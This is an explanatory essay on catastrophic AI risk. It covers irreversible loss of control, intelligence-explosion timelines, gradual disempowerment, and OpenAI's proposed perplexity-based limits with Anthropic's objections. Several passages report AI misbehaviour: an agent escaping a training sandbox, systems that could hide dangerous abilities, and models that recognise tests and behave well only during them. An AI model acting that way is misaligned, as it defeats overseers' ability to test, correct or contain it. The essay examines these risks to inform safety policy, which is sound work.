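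The same reasoning applies to physical survival. People need breathable air, a narrow range of temperatures, fresh water, food and much else, all at once. Suppose a superintelligence reshapes the world, and each of these conditions has the same independent chance of remaining in place.

| Chance for each condition | All of 10 conditions hold | All of 30 conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about one in a billion |
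| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

If the superintelligence is indifferent to people, something like the first row applies, or worse. But AI developers are trying for the bottom row, rather than drawing an outcome at random. Similarly, nearly every bridge stands because engineers choose how to arrange the steel and stone, even though nearly every possible arrangement would fall down. The conditions are also not independent, since a system that has learned from human writing that people need air will also have learned that they need food.

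Yudkowsky answers that a system can know what people value without valuing it, much as a poker player can know what an opponent wants and still try to prevent it. The disagreement is therefore about whether training instils the goals that developers intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, or sets of practice tasks with rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Developers do not choose goals at random, but training sometimes produces goals they did not intend. Nobody knows which row of the table applies to them, and the difference between 90% and 99.9% is enormous.

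The claim that good futures are rare is also a prediction about what lies past the horizon. A defender might say that it uses only what people already know about human needs, but being rare among possible futures makes good ones unlikely only if nothing selects for them, which depends on what the superhuman minds want. Someone who believes in strong unpredictability cannot claim to know that, while someone who believes in weak unpredictability can, but is then arguing from what people know about AI's goals, and the horizon adds very little to the argument.

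Engineers also learned to build safe bridges partly because earlier ones collapsed. The bridge comparison is reassuring only if AI developers can survive their failures and learn from them.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* takes its title from Altman's warning about losing control of the future. Extinction is permanent, and loss of control might be too, because a system with the goal of keeping control could use its superior abilities to stop people from regaining it. Even a small yearly risk of an irreversible disaster adds up, with a 1% chance each year coming to 63% over a century.

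Permanence mainly makes it more valuable to gather information before acting. It does not by itself make the outlook bad, since good results can be permanent too. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of producing a benefit worth 10 and a 10% chance of causing a loss. People can switch it on at once, or they can first run a test that safe systems always pass and switch it on only if it passes.

| | Permanent loss of 100 | Repairable loss of 5 |
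|---|---|---|
| Switch it on at once | −1 | 8.5 |
| The test catches half of the dangerous systems | 4 | 8.75 |
| The test catches all of them | 9 | 9 |

A test that catches half of the dangerous systems is worth 5 if the loss is permanent and only 0.25 if people can repair it. Delaying a system to test it has drawbacks, but the risk of a permanent loss justifies a much longer delay than the risk of a repairable one. All of the gain comes from what people learn from the test. If strong unpredictability were true, they could learn nothing from any test about the system's later behaviour, so they would have no reason to wait.

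People have recovered from the failures so far. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company later resumed. This is some evidence that developers can notice a mistake and stop in time, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so with systems that are better at avoiding notice.

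OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that how much developers can learn from mistakes depends on whether progress is sudden or continuous. If powerful AI arrives in one jump, developers can only rehearse for that moment and treat today's systems as far more dangerous than they look. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI now sees progress as continuous. Learning from each system is a sensible policy for problems that appear early in a mild form, such as misuse by fraudsters, but it would work badly for a problem that appears only once a system is capable enough to hide it.

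### Thirteen days in thirty-one hours

Events could also go wrong because people have too little time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, describes a scenario in which all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happen in the ten years after 1925. People first walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis, which actually lasted thirteen days, takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote of the real crisis that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

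If everything sped up tenfold, including people, history would take less time but otherwise be the same. Problems arise when technology speeds up more than people and institutions do. Human thought, conversation and learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. The paper gives an equivalent case, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

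The forecast behind this comparison is based on growth in research effort. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the systems become roughly ten times cheaper to run and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If AI and human research effort were equal, their total would be 13 times as large a year later. The paper predicts that this growth will bring a century's worth of progress in less than ten years. This forecast could easily be too fast for fields such as drug development, where experiments take a long time, and the paper also predicts slower gains there than in mathematics and computer science.

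*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that fast progress would require people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, without much trial and error. It does not claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress overall. Better AI advice could help, and governments can act quickly when they are frightened enough. In March 2020, many closed most of public life within a few weeks. But stopping an activity is easier than designing rules for something new, such as the legal rights of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space. The paper recommends starting on those rules now, before an intelligence explosion begins.

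The paper predicts a fairly detailed list of troubles, including new biological weapons, swarms of drones and rulers who use AI to make their power permanent. People could foresee all of these and still have too little time to deal with them, so the danger doesn't require an unknowable future. This makes lack of time a more plausible reason to fear catastrophe than lack of foresight. It is also easier to test, because people can measure how long institutions take to act.

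### Does the danger need an explosion?

A catastrophe might not require runaway growth. Suppose some dangerous ability stands at 100 today, people notice a problem when the ability reaches 200, and they can no longer correct it once the ability reaches 1,000. The table shows how long they have to correct it.

| Growth | Warning at 200 | Too late at 1,000 | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, adds 2 a year | year 50 | year 450 | 400 years |
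| Logistic, ceiling at 3,000 | year 35 | year 129 | 94 years |
| Exponential, 2% a year | year 35 | year 115 | 80 years |
| Hyperbolic, infinite in year 50 | year 25 | year 45 | 20 years |
| Linear, adds 200 a year | month 6 | month 54 | 4 years |
| Logistic, ceiling at 900 | year 37 | never | no limit |

Every row except the fifth starts at the same rate, 2 a year, and among those rows runaway growth leaves the least time. But linear growth with large steps leaves less time than a hyperbola that starts slowly, so critics who show that progress is linear have not shown that it is slow enough to be safe. A ceiling protects people only if it is below the dangerous level, and there is little reason to expect one that low. Even if its doubling time stayed at its recent value, METR's time horizon would rise fivefold in about eight months.

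Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI affects the world only when people build products with it and organisations change how they work. This usually takes decades, so they consider abilities measured in a laboratory the wrong thing to watch. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because a system must be shown to work on small decisions before anyone trusts it with large ones. Society can therefore adapt as it goes, and they favour resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from harms as they appear, over attempts to prevent a superintelligence.

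The economic record of 2026 supports them, since most companies still use AI lightly. But their argument is weakest inside the AI companies, where an accident can happen before the technology spreads. OpenAI's agent escaped from its sandbox during training, long before any customer could use it. Competition can also lead companies or armies to rely on a system before it has been proven, because one that expects its rival to hand over a decision to AI next year has a strong reason to do so this year.

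Slow adoption could also be how people lose control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a path with no takeover and no sudden jump:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers.
2. AI takes over these roles one at a time, and each replacement makes somebody richer or safer.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to object.
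4. Eventually people cannot reverse the process, although nobody ever chose the result.

This could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would have permanently lost the power to shape its future. The second step is already under way in some jobs. The third is less certain. Some governments that get their money from oil and barely need taxes treat their citizens badly, but Norway has a great deal of oil and treats its citizens well. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, so the result may depend on which institutions exist before people stop being needed.

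More time does not guarantee that people will use it. Climate change is slow, well measured and fairly predictable, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1988, when the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human activity was warming the planet. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that gradual change gives people time to adapt, and Vinge was right to prefer it. But whether people use that time depends on whether those who could act have a reason to, which a better forecast does not give them.

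### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

An AI company's policy now reflects the worry about losing foresight. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on a measure called perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use the measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The model's loss is the average of these over a long text, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, so the model is on average about as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

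OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes the passage, in which Pachocki also proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. The future he describes is unpredictable only in the weak sense, since he can estimate the loss at which new abilities will appear but can't say what they will be.

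There may be little time to reach such an agreement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into an industry-wide proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding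 may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A perfectly aligned system would presumably accept correction, but people who did not understand what it was doing might not know which corrections to ask for.

In the podcast interview where he spoke of the eve of the singularity, Altman said he wanted a limit so that people could still make good predictions about the future. Sanders also quotes him as saying that his confidence in nothing going wrong with full recursive self-improvement is "not super-high". Altman does not expect the limit to last forever, because he thinks people will get smarter too. Limiting AI to preserve people's foresight makes sense only if that foresight would decline gradually and people could tell how much they had left. Perplexity is a strange gauge for this purpose, because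 it measures how well models predict text rather than how well people predict the future.

Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI published commercially sensitive figures to start the discussion, but without the details Constantin lists, the proposal does not yet restrain anyone.

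Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and raises three objections to using loss as a limit.

First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

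Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by training a model in a way that raises its loss without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because −ln p becomes infinite when p is zero, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler change would be enough. If one token in a thousand is of some unimportant kind, and the developer trains the model to give such tokens a probability of one in a billion, the average loss rises by about 0.02, which would hide about a year of progress at OpenAI's earlier pace.

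The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan as calling potentially "a more dangerous path". If faulty training environments are already causing incidents, this is a serious drawback. Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The last two come closer to measuring whether people can stay in control.

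Comparing models from different companies is a smaller problem. Each company tests its models on its own code, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. For example, a loss of 1.5 per word is 1.0 per token if words average 1.5 tokens, but 0.75 if they average two. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test, and measuring loss per character would remove the effect of how each model splits text.

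Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that continues while the limit is in force. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms without using them in larger models, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. Reinforcement learning alone may also be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a flawed standard would slow development somewhat and people could improve it later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise welcomes perplexity as a good measure, though the field needs others too.

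Whatever measure is used, the proposal requires developers to show that their safeguards work before they go further, so they need tests that reveal how a model will behave in real use. Pachocki expects models to become more aware that people are testing them. Anthropic has already seen this in Claude Mythos 5.2, which voices suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, and the company says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in November 2026. A harmless model may notice a test as readily as a dangerous one, so suspicion doesn't prove bad intent. But if dangerous systems recognised every test and behaved well during it, the tests would catch none of them. In the earlier example of a permanent loss, a system that had passed its test would then be worth −1, the same as an untested one.
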